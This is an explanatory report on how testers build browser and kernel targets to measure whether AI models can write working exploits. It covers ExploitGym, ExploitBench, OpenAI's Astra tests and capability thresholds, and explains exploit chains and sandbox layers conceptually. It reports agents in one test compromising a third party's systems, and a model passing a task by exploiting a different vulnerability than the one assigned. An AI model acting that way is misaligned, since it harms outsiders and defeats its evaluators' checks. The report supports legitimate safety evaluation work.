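# Building realistic browser, mobile and kernel targets for testing AI exploitation

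## What an exploitation test needs from its target

An exploitation test measures whether an AI model can use a software flaw to take control of the system running that software. A tester gives the model a working copy of a browser, a phone or an operating system, sets a goal, such as reading a file it isn't permitted to read, and checks whether the model achieved it. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and outside firms run them too. The results help a developer decide who may use the model and what safeguards it needs.

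The target is the system that the model attacks. Browsers and phones ship with layers of defences, called mitigations, that security engineers have added over decades. Mitigations make vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. A hardened build is a version of the target with the same mitigations that ordinary users receive. A model that breaks into a target without these mitigations may have done something difficult, but it has not shown that it could break into the browser on somebody's laptop.

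### From a flaw to control of the device

A web page may be malicious, so the browser handles it in a separate process (a running program with its own memory). The operating system prevents that process from reading the user's files or starting other programs. This confinement is a sandbox, a boundary that contains a program, or part of its memory, even after an attacker has taken over the program. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It runs beneath these programs, controls the hardware and keeps programs apart.

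Now suppose the code that handles web pages sometimes loses track of which memory it owns. That is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break one of the software's security rules. Somebody writes a page that triggers the flaw and crashes the process. This page is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw exists and that a web page can reach it, but the attacker has only crashed a browser tab. With more work, the attacker may be able to use the same flaw to do something small but dependable, such as read one chosen memory address. Exploit writers call this ability a primitive. A few primitives together can be enough to make the process run the attacker's own code. A page that does this is an exploit, because it turns the vulnerability into a real security effect.

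The attacker is still in the sandbox. Getting out usually takes a second vulnerability, in a part of the browser or operating system that the sandboxed process can communicate with, and a second exploit. Control of the kernel may take a third. A series of exploits that takes an attacker from a web page or an app to control of the device is called a full chain. Some browsers add another barrier inside the process that runs the page. Chrome, for example, runs the code in web pages on an engine called V8, which has its own sandbox around the memory that holds a page's objects. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this sandbox is meant to keep a flaw in V8 from exposing the rest of the browser.

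The steps differ widely in difficulty. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave models 41 known V8 vulnerabilities and their patches, and tracked how far each model got in 300 turns. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the flawed code and crashed the engine. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past V8's sandbox, and only on one vulnerability. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly, ran its own code on 18 of the 41. A benchmark that counted only crashes would have missed most of the gap between Mythos Preview and the other models.

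OpenAI has published counts for the Linux kernel that separate the same stages. According to Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos*, a Romanian report on an announcement of 5 November 2026, an automated system built around GPT-6 Cyber flagged 2,308 possible problems. It reproduced 1,724 of them in tests and produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user administrator privileges. The first count is more than twice the last, so how large the result looks depends on which one is reported.

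Lee and Brumley's 41 vulnerabilities were n-days, meaning somebody had already disclosed or patched them. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model that attacks with zero-days has to find them first, which is a separate skill from exploiting them.

### The parts of a test environment

A test environment needs a build of the target, the target's defences, tools for inspecting it, a way to reset it, isolation from everything else, and a way to check whether the exploit worked.

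The build is one exact version of the software, compiled in one particular way. The version determines which vulnerabilities are present, and how it is compiled determines what happens when one is triggered. Developers often compile programs with sanitizers, extra checks that halt the program at its first illegal use of memory, because this makes bugs easy to spot. It also prevents an attacker from exploiting them, since the program stops before the attacker can make use of the error. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) assembled 898 tasks from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Most of the ordinary programs came from a bug-finding service that compiles with sanitizers, and the team had to rebuild every one without them. Lee and Brumley keep sanitizer builds for grading. Each of their tasks includes five builds of the vulnerable version and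 four of the repaired one, so that the grader can confirm, for instance, that an input crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

A target also includes its defences, which a tester can often turn on or off separately. For example, address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so that an attacker who can write to memory does not know where to write. Wang and colleagues made ASLR, the V8 sandbox and several other defences switchable, so a tester can keep the vulnerability and the model the same and see how much a given defence hinders exploitation.

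Debugging tools let the model see what its attempts do. A failed exploit usually just crashes the program, and the model can learn little from the crash without a debugger, which pauses a program and displays its memory. Real attackers can often study a copy of the target on their own machines, so a test that withholds these tools may put the model at a disadvantage to them. Lee and Brumley supplied V8's source code and debuggers, and let the model rebuild the engine with any extra instrumentation it wanted. They then ran each submission against unmodified binaries so that the model's changes to the engine couldn't improve its score. Kernels are harder to debug because the debugger has to watch the software that runs the machine. Wang and colleagues list poor visibility and limited feedback after a crash among the reasons models did worse on kernels.

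Attempts also leave damage behind. A reset returns the target to a known condition, often by restoring a snapshot (a saved machine state), so that damage from one attempt doesn't hinder or help the next. In ExploitGym, the model can request a clean target from a control server at any time.

Isolation keeps the attack inside the test. The model is writing working attack code, and the surrounding systems may be easier to break into than the target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts an incident in which agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems.

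Finally, the test needs a way to verify that the exploit worked without relying on the model's claim. An automatic check that does this is called an oracle. A common form is the flag, a secret placed where only a successful exploit could read it. Wang and colleagues generate a new flag for each target and accept nothing else as evidence that a model ran unauthorized code. Lee and Brumley also check the intermediate stages of an exploit. To test a claimed ability to read memory, their grader writes a random number to memory and checks whether the model can retrieve it.

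The terms of an attempt matter as much as the build, defences and tools, and together they make up a test's configuration. The terms are the access the model starts with, what it knows about the vulnerability and how long it has. ExploitGym's standard limit is two hours per task. When Wang and colleagues allowed six, Claude Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well past the second hour, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had almost stopped after thirty minutes. A failure at two hours therefore doesn't show that a model would fail with more time.

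### Errors in both directions

Fidelity is how closely a target behaves like the deployed system in the respects that matter to an exploit. Leaving out a defence is the familiar way to lose fidelity, and it makes the target too easy to exploit. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had written exploits for the Firefox browser in two cases. The exploits worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, most importantly the sandbox, and the company expected that the complete Firefox would have contained them. In its account of one of the exploits, Anthropic added that Claude was not yet writing full exploit chains.

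ExploitGym gives an idea of how much the defences matter. With its switchable defences off, seven models produced a total of 369 successful exploits. When Wang and colleagues repeated those tasks with standard defences on, 69 succeeded.

| Model | Successes, defences off | Successes on the same tasks, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
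| Four other models | 38 | 0 |

Some of the fall is probably luck, because each model had one try per task, the team repeated only the successes, and a model that solves a hard task once will not solve it every time. But luck is a poor explanation for four models dropping to zero. The defences also changed the comparison between models. GPT-5.4 had about a third as many successes as Mythos Preview in the first column and a fifteenth as many in the second. GPT-5.4 lost an impressive V8 exploit, which it had developed from an input that only produced an error message in the ordinary release build. With the defences back on, it could no longer get its code to run.

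A target can also be too hard, or impossible, to exploit. Suppose that a phone's graphics driver, the software through which the kernel operates the graphics chip, has a vulnerability. The tester uses a virtual device, a phone reproduced in software, which has no such chip and so does not load the driver. An attack that works on the real phone cannot work here, and the model's failure does not show whether it could have carried out that attack. Much smaller omissions can have the same effect. *FrontierCyber*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers, notes that installing a default app, enabling a service or adding a browser extension can each "create or remove a path".

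Whether an omission is an error sometimes depends on the deployed system. Linux user namespaces, where ordinary programs can use them, let those programs reach a good deal of kernel code that they otherwise could not. A tester who turns the feature off adds a defence, which makes the target more realistic if the systems of interest ship with it off, but harder to exploit than those systems if they ship with it on.

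Impossible tasks are hard to recognise. Not every vulnerability is exploitable, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have a known working exploit for every task. Some of the failures they recorded may be on tasks that even the best human expert would have failed, but nobody knows how many.

The same target can lead a test to both overstate and understate a model's ability. Many tests of V8 use d8, a small program that runs the engine without the rest of the browser. Because d8 has no browser sandbox, an exploit is complete once it runs code in the process, whereas in Chrome it would still have to escape the sandbox. There is also no browser outside the process, so a model that might have found a way into it has nothing to attack. d8 also includes functions for developers, such as ones that read files and run system commands, which web pages don't have. Wang and colleagues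 had to remove these because a model could otherwise have used them to get the flag without exploiting anything.

How well a test result predicts performance against the deployed system depends on whether the target is easier or harder to exploit than that system. If the target is easier in every respect, a failure is informative: a model that cannot exploit it without a sandbox, for example, is unlikely to succeed with one. A success is much less informative. If the target is harder in every respect, the reverse holds. Most targets are easier in some respects and harder in others, so neither a success nor a failure means much until the tester has stated the configuration and someone has considered what it lacks.

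### Why developers need hardened targets

Developers have tied consequences to these results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, last updated 15 April 2025) sets out levels of dangerous ability and what the company must do when a model reaches them. A model with access to tools reaches Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity, if it "can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and can do this "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it "can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when "given only a high level desired goal".

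The level below, High, covers automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model at High needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If the test target is too easy, a developer could therefore stop a project for no good reason, but if it is too hard, the developer could miss a dangerous model, which seems worse.

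To match OpenAI's definition, a test must involve zero-days rather than known vulnerabilities. The targets must be hardened, which rules out a browser without its sandbox. There must also be "many" of them, so a single browser is not enough, however well defended. OpenAI did not specify in the definition which defences make a system hardened or how many systems are enough, so the company has to judge both itself.

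OpenAI repeated this wording on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra, and again on 1 September, when it concluded that Astra had reached that level. By then the company was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Yet The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian report on the November launch, still describes Critical in terms that match the first half of the 2025 definition.

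For a long time, few tests met such a definition. In December 2025, OpenAI was still describing its models' progress by their scores on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden secret to find. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. None of the eleven earlier benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared with ExploitGym had a browser or kernel target. Cheng and colleagues recall that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure it.

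Tests on hardened systems were rare before 2026, when developers and contractors began to report them. For example, OpenAI said that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken over a hardened operating system, and Irregular attacked phones and other real systems.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an exploit for a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, and it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reported that Astra fully compromised a browser, including its sandbox. Neither company named the browser it used, so an outsider cannot tell whether the results conflict or the targets were just different.

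## Browser targets, from a bare JavaScript engine to a complete browser

A tester can build a browser target from the JavaScript engine alone, from a whole browser with some defences removed, or from the release that users download. Most published results come from the engine alone. An engine runs in a container (an isolated package that holds a program and the files it needs), takes a script as input and restarts quickly, which suits a benchmark with dozens or hundreds of tasks. But an engine-only target lacks most of the barriers between a web page and the user's files.

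### The layers of a browser

The innermost layer is the engine, which is V8 in Chrome and SpiderMonkey in Firefox. It runs the JavaScript in a page, as well as WebAssembly, a compact format for programs written in languages such as C++. To run code quickly, V8 translates the most frequently run parts into machine instructions while the page is open, based on assumptions about what kinds of object the code will handle. If an assumption is wrong and V8 doesn't detect this, it may treat one kind of object as another, an error called type confusion, and read or write memory that it shouldn't.

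V8's own sandbox limits the damage. V8 keeps a page's objects in an area of memory called the heap. Without the sandbox, some of those objects contain plain memory addresses, called pointers, and an attacker who overwrites one can make V8 read or write elsewhere in the process. With the sandbox on, according to Wang and colleagues, the object instead contains an index into a table where V8 looks up the address. An attacker who overwrites the index can only select another entry in the table, so they need a further weakness to reach the rest of the process.

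The engine runs inside a confined process that Chrome's developers call the renderer, which also contains the code that lays out and draws the page. Cheng and colleagues compare running code in the renderer to taking over an entire tab. The attacker can see and change what is in the tab but is still inside the process sandbox.

The browser process runs outside that sandbox. It manages the windows, saves downloads and carries out requests from the page processes, and it has roughly the same access to the computer as the user. An attacker can escape a page process through a flaw in how the browser process handles those requests, or through a flaw in the kernel. An attacker who escapes through the browser process still needs a privilege escalation, an exploit that turns an ordinary account's access into an administrator's, to control the whole machine.

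The main published tests cover different parts of this route.

| Test | Engine's sandbox | Page-process sandbox | Furthest success reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, defences off | Off | Absent | Model's own code in the d8 process |
| ExploitGym, defences on | On | Absent | Model's own code in the d8 process |
| ExploitBench | On | Absent | Model's own code in the d8 process |
| Anthropic's Firefox tests | None (Firefox does not use V8) | Removed | An exploit that the complete browser would probably have contained |
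| OpenAI's browser test of Astra | As in the stable release | As in the stable release | Commands on the host computer |

### ExploitGym: the same bugs with defences off and on

ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, has 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. For each task, the model gets the source code and build scripts, the compiled target, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it, but by default it doesn't get the patch. The model develops an exploit using a coding tool from the company that made it, such as OpenAI's Codex, and runs the exploit against a remote copy of the target to obtain the flag. Two AI judges then check that the exploit used the intended vulnerability.

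Wang and colleagues accessed the models through programmes in which Anthropic and OpenAI switch off their usual safeguards for approved researchers, so the scores reflect performance without those safeguards. When the team turned OpenAI's usual filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, the model got no further than exploring its environment.

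The V8 bugs come from Chrome's public issue tracker. Wang and colleagues used only reports from after V8's developers had turned the sandbox on by default in 2024, so that a test with the sandbox on would match how V8 normally ran. Some reports came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated system for feeding programs unusual inputs until something breaks. Google keeps those inputs private, so the team recovered triggers from the tests that developers had added with their fixes. Other reports came from people who had attached an input. The team then built V8 at each vulnerable revision, checked that the input still triggered the bug, and kept 185 of the 403 candidates.

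Models did better on the human reports than on the ClusterFuzz ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest that automatically discovered crashes are often less useful to an attacker. The share of the 185 that a model solves therefore depends partly on how many came from ClusterFuzz.

Each target runs d8 in a container under an unprivileged account. The team removed almost everything that d8 adds to the engine, including its functions for reading files and running commands. They left a timer, background threads and a tool for converting objects to data, because some of the real triggers need them. The defences have two switches, one that turns on ASLR in the operating system and one that compiles V8 with its sandbox.

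With both defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 38 of the 185 bugs, GPT-5.5 exploited 27 and GPT-5.4 exploited 15. The other four models exploited seven between them. With both defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 17, GPT-5.5 exploited three and the other five models exploited none.

Because Wang and colleagues reran only the successes, a bug that Mythos Preview missed the first time but could have exploited on another try, even with the defences on, does not appear among its 17. The team also published results only for both defences together, so the figures don't show how much of the fall came from the V8 sandbox and how much from ASLR.

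The defences on V8 hindered Mythos Preview less than those on ordinary programs did. It kept 17 of its 38 successes on V8 but only 25 of 107 on ordinary programs. GPT-5.5 lost nearly nine in ten of its successes in both domains. Mythos Preview's smaller loss on V8 may be partly because the models could draw on published work, as Wang and colleagues saw them escape the V8 sandbox with known techniques. Such techniques tend to stop working as V8's developers change the engine, so the sandbox in a two-year-old build may be easier for a model to escape than the one in today's Chrome.

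### ExploitBench: how far a model gets with the sandbox on

In Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, also from May 2026, V8's sandbox is on in every run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the benchmark's scores, describes the targets as default release builds with the sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries enabled. (A stack canary is a secret value next to a function's saved data. If an attacker overwrites the data, the value usually changes and the program stops.)

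Some of the builds are more modern than others, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the ordinary hardening as present "where supported by the pinned V8 revision". Lee and Brumley date all 41 bugs to 2024 or later, but the set includes CVE-2023-6702, and a CVE identifier normally contains the year of registration. The oldest targets may therefore lack some defences that a current V8 has.

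The model starts with different information than in ExploitGym. It gets the patch and the source code history up to the fix, but no input that triggers the bug. An attacker who reads a newly published fix before many users have installed it is in much the same position.

Lee and Brumley supply the source code, debuggers, five vulnerable builds and four repaired ones. The vulnerable builds are a release build and a debug build, each with and without a sanitizer, plus a fifth build that records which lines of code ran. The repaired builds have the same configurations as the first four. The model has 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one action, and can submit any number of inputs within them.

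Each model made three separate attempts at each bug, and Lee and Brumley count a stage if the model reached it in any of the three. The table shows on how many of the 41 bugs each model reached each stage. It covers the four models that got furthest in the main arm, where every model ran with the same simple software around it and no coaching.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
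|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Built a primitive inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Built a primitive outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three publicly available models in the table could each manipulate memory inside the sandbox on a dozen or more bugs, but they almost never got out of it. GPT-5.5 has two bugs in the row for primitives outside the sandbox, but Lee and Brumley describe only one as a real crossing. Mythos Preview gained primitives outside the sandbox on 21 bugs and ran its own code on 18 of those. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 similarly did well on V8 when the sandbox and ASLR were off but rarely succeeded when they were on.

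Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have changed this for the public models. The models' failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, where one would expect them if the models had run out of turns. Mythos Preview usually finished between turns 110 and 200 on the bugs it exploited. This is decent evidence against a shortage of turns, but some models stop early on their own, and the results don't show what a model that stopped at turn 150 would have done with the other 150.

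How far the models got also depended on the kind of bug. Public models made most of their progress on type confusion in WebAssembly, where the relevant code is fairly compact. They built no primitives from bugs in V8's optimising compiler, where a flaw may depend on when the compiler compiles a function and the order in which it applies its changes. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included both kinds. A test with mostly WebAssembly bugs would make the public models look closer to Mythos Preview than they are.

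The totals varied with small changes to the setup. In a second arm, software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early and to submit something if it had gone fifty turns without doing so. With these prompts, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 bugs, two fewer than without them. Cheng and colleagues report that it succeeded on 21 different bugs across both arms. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one bug when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's Codex in place of their own software. A week later, Cheng and colleagues reported that the best result for any other model on the public scoreboard was two bugs, again only with software from the model's developer.

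Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of 41 bugs (44%) in ExploitBench, but on only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym with the defences on. The target is similar, so the gap must come mostly from the rest of the configuration. ExploitBench allows three attempts per bug and counts a success in any of them. It also supplies the patch, and its bugs may be more exploitable than ExploitGym's, which include many fuzzer crashes. The length of each attempt probably explains less of the gap, because Mythos Preview averaged 289 model calls per ExploitGym task, close to ExploitBench's limit of 300 turns. Neither percentage measures how often the model can exploit V8 in general.

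### v8CTF, a public engine target

Google's ongoing v8CTF program tests the same skill in human researchers, who must exploit the version of V8 deployed on Google's servers and retrieve a flag. Google pays $10,000 for the first valid exploit of a given bug in a given deployed version, even if the bug was already known. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to test whether a model could do this work.

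v8CTF has one advantage as a yardstick: Google keeps changing the version, so an entrant cannot rely on a sandbox escape that worked two years ago. The reward also gives some idea of how much Google values a working exploit, even when everybody knows about the bug.

One ExploitBench bug, CVE-2023-6702, allows a direct comparison with v8CTF entrants. Its known exploits were unreliable. Lee and the original v8CTF exploit's author had discussed a more reliable approach but dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that approach, and Cheng and colleagues report that the resulting exploit worked almost every time. Since the approach had not been published for this bug, the model probably did more than repeat an exploit it had read.

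### What a pass in d8 leaves out

Running code in d8 is the top result in both benchmarks, but an attacker who did the same in Chrome would still be inside the process sandbox. OpenAI describes ExploitBench as "not a full Chrome renderer or production browser deployment".

ExploitGym's defence switches do not make d8, V8's standalone shell, equivalent to a complete browser. In their case study of GPT-5.4, Wang and colleagues write that the V8 sandbox and the renderer's sandbox both blocked its exploit once they had restored the defences. But d8 has no renderer, and the two switches they list for V8 cover only ASLR and the V8 sandbox. The experiment can show that GPT-5.4 failed against those two defences, though it is hard to see how it could have tested the renderer's sandbox.

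In a browser, V8 also shares its process with other code, such as the code that lays out the page and handles images. That code uses memory too, so an exploit that depends on where objects lie in memory may need more work before it runs reliably in a real tab. The extra code also gives an attacker other things to corrupt or exploit, and may offer a route that d8 lacks.

Neither benchmark tests whether an exploit would work on a stranger's computer, because the model knows exactly which build it faces and can practise on a copy. Lee and Brumley list uncertainty about the browser version and a different memory state among the problems they do not grade. They do require an exploit to succeed in three rounds with different memory layouts, so it cannot just reuse an address from an earlier run. A person attacking real users would also have to cope with several versions of the browser, and a failed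 attempt might crash the tab and alert someone.

Lee and Brumley say that their targets have the same configuration as in real life. That description is fair for the engine, at least on the newer builds, but not for the browser.

### Later scores on the engine benchmarks

By September 2026, ExploitBench could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The model had five attempts at each bug. It earned full marks if it ran its own code in any attempt, and otherwise its score depended on how many stages it had reached across all five. A score of 100% therefore means that it ran its own code in all 41 targets. OpenAI had also changed the scoring slightly and updated the software that ran the tests, which raised scores a little.

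That does not mean Astra exploited all 41 bugs. In one task, OpenAI gave it the description and patch for CVE-2023-6702, the bug on which Mythos Preview had surprised Lee. Astra failed to turn that bug into a working exploit, but the task still counted as solved because Astra recalled a different vulnerability in the old build, CVE-2024-0517, and used that to run its own code.

OpenAI suspects that exposure to historical vulnerabilities inflated the score, and this example shows one way that can happen. An old build contains every vulnerability that developers had not yet fixed at the time, and a newer model may have read about many of them. Writing a working exploit still takes considerable skill, but the model can use any vulnerability it knows about instead of having to exploit the one it was given. ExploitGym's judges would have rejected the attempt.

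To get round the problem, OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra ran its own code in this test much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. The test is stronger evidence of general ability than the perfect score, because Astra could not have learned about these bugs in training. The zero-days also show that a model given a recent bug may exploit a different one. Both results come from tests with the access that OpenAI reserves for advanced defensive work, which ordinary users don't have.

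OpenAI also ran a revised version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks, of which 181 are V8 bugs. The model was offline throughout. OpenAI limited how much text the model could write, but not how long it could take. Astra again did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not say whether the defences were on, so the result cannot be compared with either of Mythos Preview's scores, 38 and 17.

ExploitBench scores are also hard to compare. Epoch AI plots the average share of the 16 stages that a model reaches in its attempts, whereas OpenAI's figure combines the five attempts before averaging over the bugs. A later port of the benchmark to the Inspect testing framework gives the model one attempt per bug by default, cuts the container off from the network and adds a five-hour limit. Its maintainers warn that even the settings closest to the original don't reproduce the historical environments exactly.

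OpenAI used another engine benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, with 183 vulnerabilities in V8 and Firefox's SpiderMonkey. Its targets can be simpler because the model only has to find a vulnerability and write a proof of concept that triggers it. The results give some evidence of whether a model could find its own bugs for an attack, which neither ExploitGym nor ExploitBench was designed to measure, but they don't show whether the model could exploit those bugs.

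### Firefox with its defences reduced

In early 2026, Anthropic moved from benchmark bugs toward a browser that people use by running tests on Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6's two exploits worked only without the process sandbox, so they got through about as many layers of defense as an exploit that passes in d8, though d8 runs a different browser's engine.

It is unclear how much of Firefox's protection remained. In March, Anthropic said it had removed some defences. In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that February's strongest models "could only barely develop exploits in simulated scenarios with most defense measures disabled". That sentence does not name Firefox, but they probably meant the same tests, because Opus 4.6 dates from February. Disabling "most" defences would leave a less protected browser than "some" suggests.

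The later benchmarks support the modest reading of the Firefox result. Opus 4.6 exploited only two of ExploitGym's V8 bugs with the defences off and none with them on. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in ExploitBench as they had in Firefox: every model triggered bugs easily, but building something useful from them was harder.

Cheng and colleagues then say that Mythos Preview can build complete exploits for the world's most widely used software. The two benchmarks they discuss could not establish that for a browser, because neither tests anything beyond the engine. The claim has to rest on Anthropic's separate tests, in which Mythos Preview searched for zero-days and built exploits for them. Anthropic describes those tests as qualitative.

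### OpenAI's tests on a hardened browser and operating system

OpenAI's expert-led assessment of Astra, published in September 2026, tested the model on a widely used browser, not just a JavaScript engine. A separate test used an operating system kernel. In both, Astra had to find unreported vulnerabilities and turn them into working exploits.

Astra ran in Codex at the highest reasoning setting OpenAI mentions, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working in parallel on parts of the job). It started with a goal, the target's source code and builds, and common tools such as debuggers and disassemblers, which turn machine instructions into readable text. OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety and checked the results. They were not allowed to offer ideas, point Astra to promising code or steer it away from dead ends, all of which researchers normally do when they work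 with AI.

After 29 hours, Astra had a chain that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the build lacked some of the security mitigations in the version users receive. They asked Astra to adapt the chain to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. OpenAI had said two days before the system card that the chain ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened an HTML file.

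The second success matters much more. If OpenAI had stopped after 29 hours, it would have reported a break-in to a browser build that nobody was using. Even specialists who had set out to test a hardened target made this mistake. A build can look complete and run normally but still lack mitigations. Testing the official release, as OpenAI eventually did, is a good safeguard because the tester no longer has to reproduce the vendor's build settings.

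In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary account to full administrator rights within 12 hours. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several vulnerabilities into a chain, but in the system card two days later it wrote that Astra had found several and used one of them to complete the exploit. A chain would suggest that the system's defences took more effort to overcome.

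OpenAI withheld the product names, the detailed configurations and the workings of the exploits because the affected systems might not yet have patches. That is a good reason, but the omissions leave large gaps in what outsiders know.

| Matter | What OpenAI disclosed | What OpenAI did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Browser version | First a build without some mitigations, then the official stable release | The product, the version number and the operating system underneath |
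| Browser settings | Some production mitigations were missing at first | Which ones, and whether the stable release ran with its default settings |
| Operating system | A hardened configuration, with the latest source code | The product, and which defences made it hardened |
| Human help | A starting prompt, supervision, validation and a later request to adapt the browser chain | The prompts themselves |
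| Time | 29 hours and then 12 for the browser, up to 12 for the operating system | How much work the subagents did in that time |
| Attempts | Experts supervised "several" long evaluations | How many runs or targets there were, and how many failed |
| Reliability | Working exploits in both cases | How often each exploit worked when repeated |

The number of attempts is probably the most serious omission. If OpenAI tried one browser once, the result suggests that Astra can do this fairly dependably. If it tried ten and reported only the one Astra broke into, the result shows only that Astra can sometimes break into a hardened browser, which is still alarming. The elapsed time is also hard to interpret, because 64 subagents working in parallel for 41 hours could have done far more than one researcher could in that time.

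The request to adapt the chain slightly qualifies the claim of autonomy. The request included no instructions on how to exploit anything, but the experts noticed that the first target was incomplete and told Astra to continue. OpenAI does not say whether Astra would have recognised this without them.

OpenAI does not say whether the browser fetched the HTML file from a website or opened it from the computer's disk. Browsers treat local files differently from web pages in some respects, and a victim would have to obtain and open a local file rather than just follow a link. To test an attack through the web, the tester should deliver the exploit from a server.

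OpenAI reported a browser escape and, separately, a privilege escalation, but did not report combining them. The browser chain ended with commands running outside the sandbox, and the operating system exploit began from an ordinary account. If both worked on the same computer, an attacker might combine them to go from a web page to full control. But OpenAI has not said that the browser ran on the hardened system.

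## Kernel targets and debugging access

A tester can run a browser engine in a container and restart it when it crashes, but can't do this with a kernel, because a container uses the host computer's kernel. The programs in a container are ordinary processes on the host, and the host's kernel isolates them by limiting the files, processes and network connections they can see. A model that attacked the kernel from inside a container would be attacking the computer that runs the test.

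The tester would also have little choice of which kernel to target, since all containers on a computer share the same one. A failed exploit could crash the machine and every other test on it, while a successful one could give the model control of the program that grades it.

### A separate kernel in a virtual machine

A virtual machine solves these problems by giving the target its own kernel. Linux tests commonly use QEMU with KVM. QEMU imitates a computer's disks, network card and other hardware, while KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, lets the virtual machine's code run directly on the host's processor. The target's kernel boots much as it would on a physical computer, and if an exploit crashes it, the host keeps running.

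A model that takes over the target's kernel gains control of only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it needs another vulnerability in QEMU or KVM. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* describes one from 2026 that lets code in a KVM virtual machine attack the host's kernel.

QEMU emulates simpler hardware than a real laptop has, so a virtual machine is better for testing vulnerabilities in the kernel's general code, such as networking and memory management, than vulnerabilities in drivers.

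### ExploitGym's kernel targets

In ExploitGym, each connection to a kernel target starts its own QEMU/KVM virtual machine. The model's code runs inside it as an unprivileged process confined by nsjail. Nsjail restricts the process's resources, namespaces (private views of parts of the system) and capabilities (the separate powers that make up an administrator's authority in Linux).

Wang and colleagues put the flag on a raw block device, a virtual disk that programs read directly rather than through files. A file that only root, the administrator account, can read would be a less reliable test, because Linux can let an ordinary user become root inside a user namespace without exploiting anything. According to *The Linux Kernel threat model* in the Linux kernel documentation, users hold every capability inside their own namespace but cannot do things that affect the rest of the system, such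 as changing the time or loading kernel modules. Root inside a user namespace cannot open the block device, so the model has to gain privileges over the whole virtual machine.

The kernel targets have two switches. One controls KASLR, the kernel's version of ASLR, which loads the kernel at a different address each time the machine starts. The other controls whether unprivileged processes can create user namespaces. Inside one, a process can mount certain filesystems or set up its own network, which runs kernel code that ordinary users otherwise cannot reach.

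KASLR makes a vulnerability harder to exploit but leaves it reachable, whereas blocking user namespaces can make the vulnerable code unreachable and the task impossible. There are no switches for the kernel's other defences, so a kernel with "defences off" still has some.

### kernelCTF and syzbot

ExploitGym's 193 kernel vulnerabilities come from two Google projects. One of them, kernelCTF, pays people to exploit Linux kernels that Google maintains as targets. Google (2023) started it to focus on the latest stable kernel and its own experimental mitigations, and set the maximum payment at $133,337 per submission. Participants connect to a live machine and must capture a flag.

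An older version of Google's rules, from when the main target ran Linux 6.1, describes three kinds of target. The main one runs the latest long-term support release, and Google updates it every two to four weeks. Another has Google's experimental mitigations switched on, and Google updates it far less often so that participants have more known vulnerabilities to use against the mitigations. The third follows the kernel in Container-Optimized OS, Google's operating system for cloud servers.

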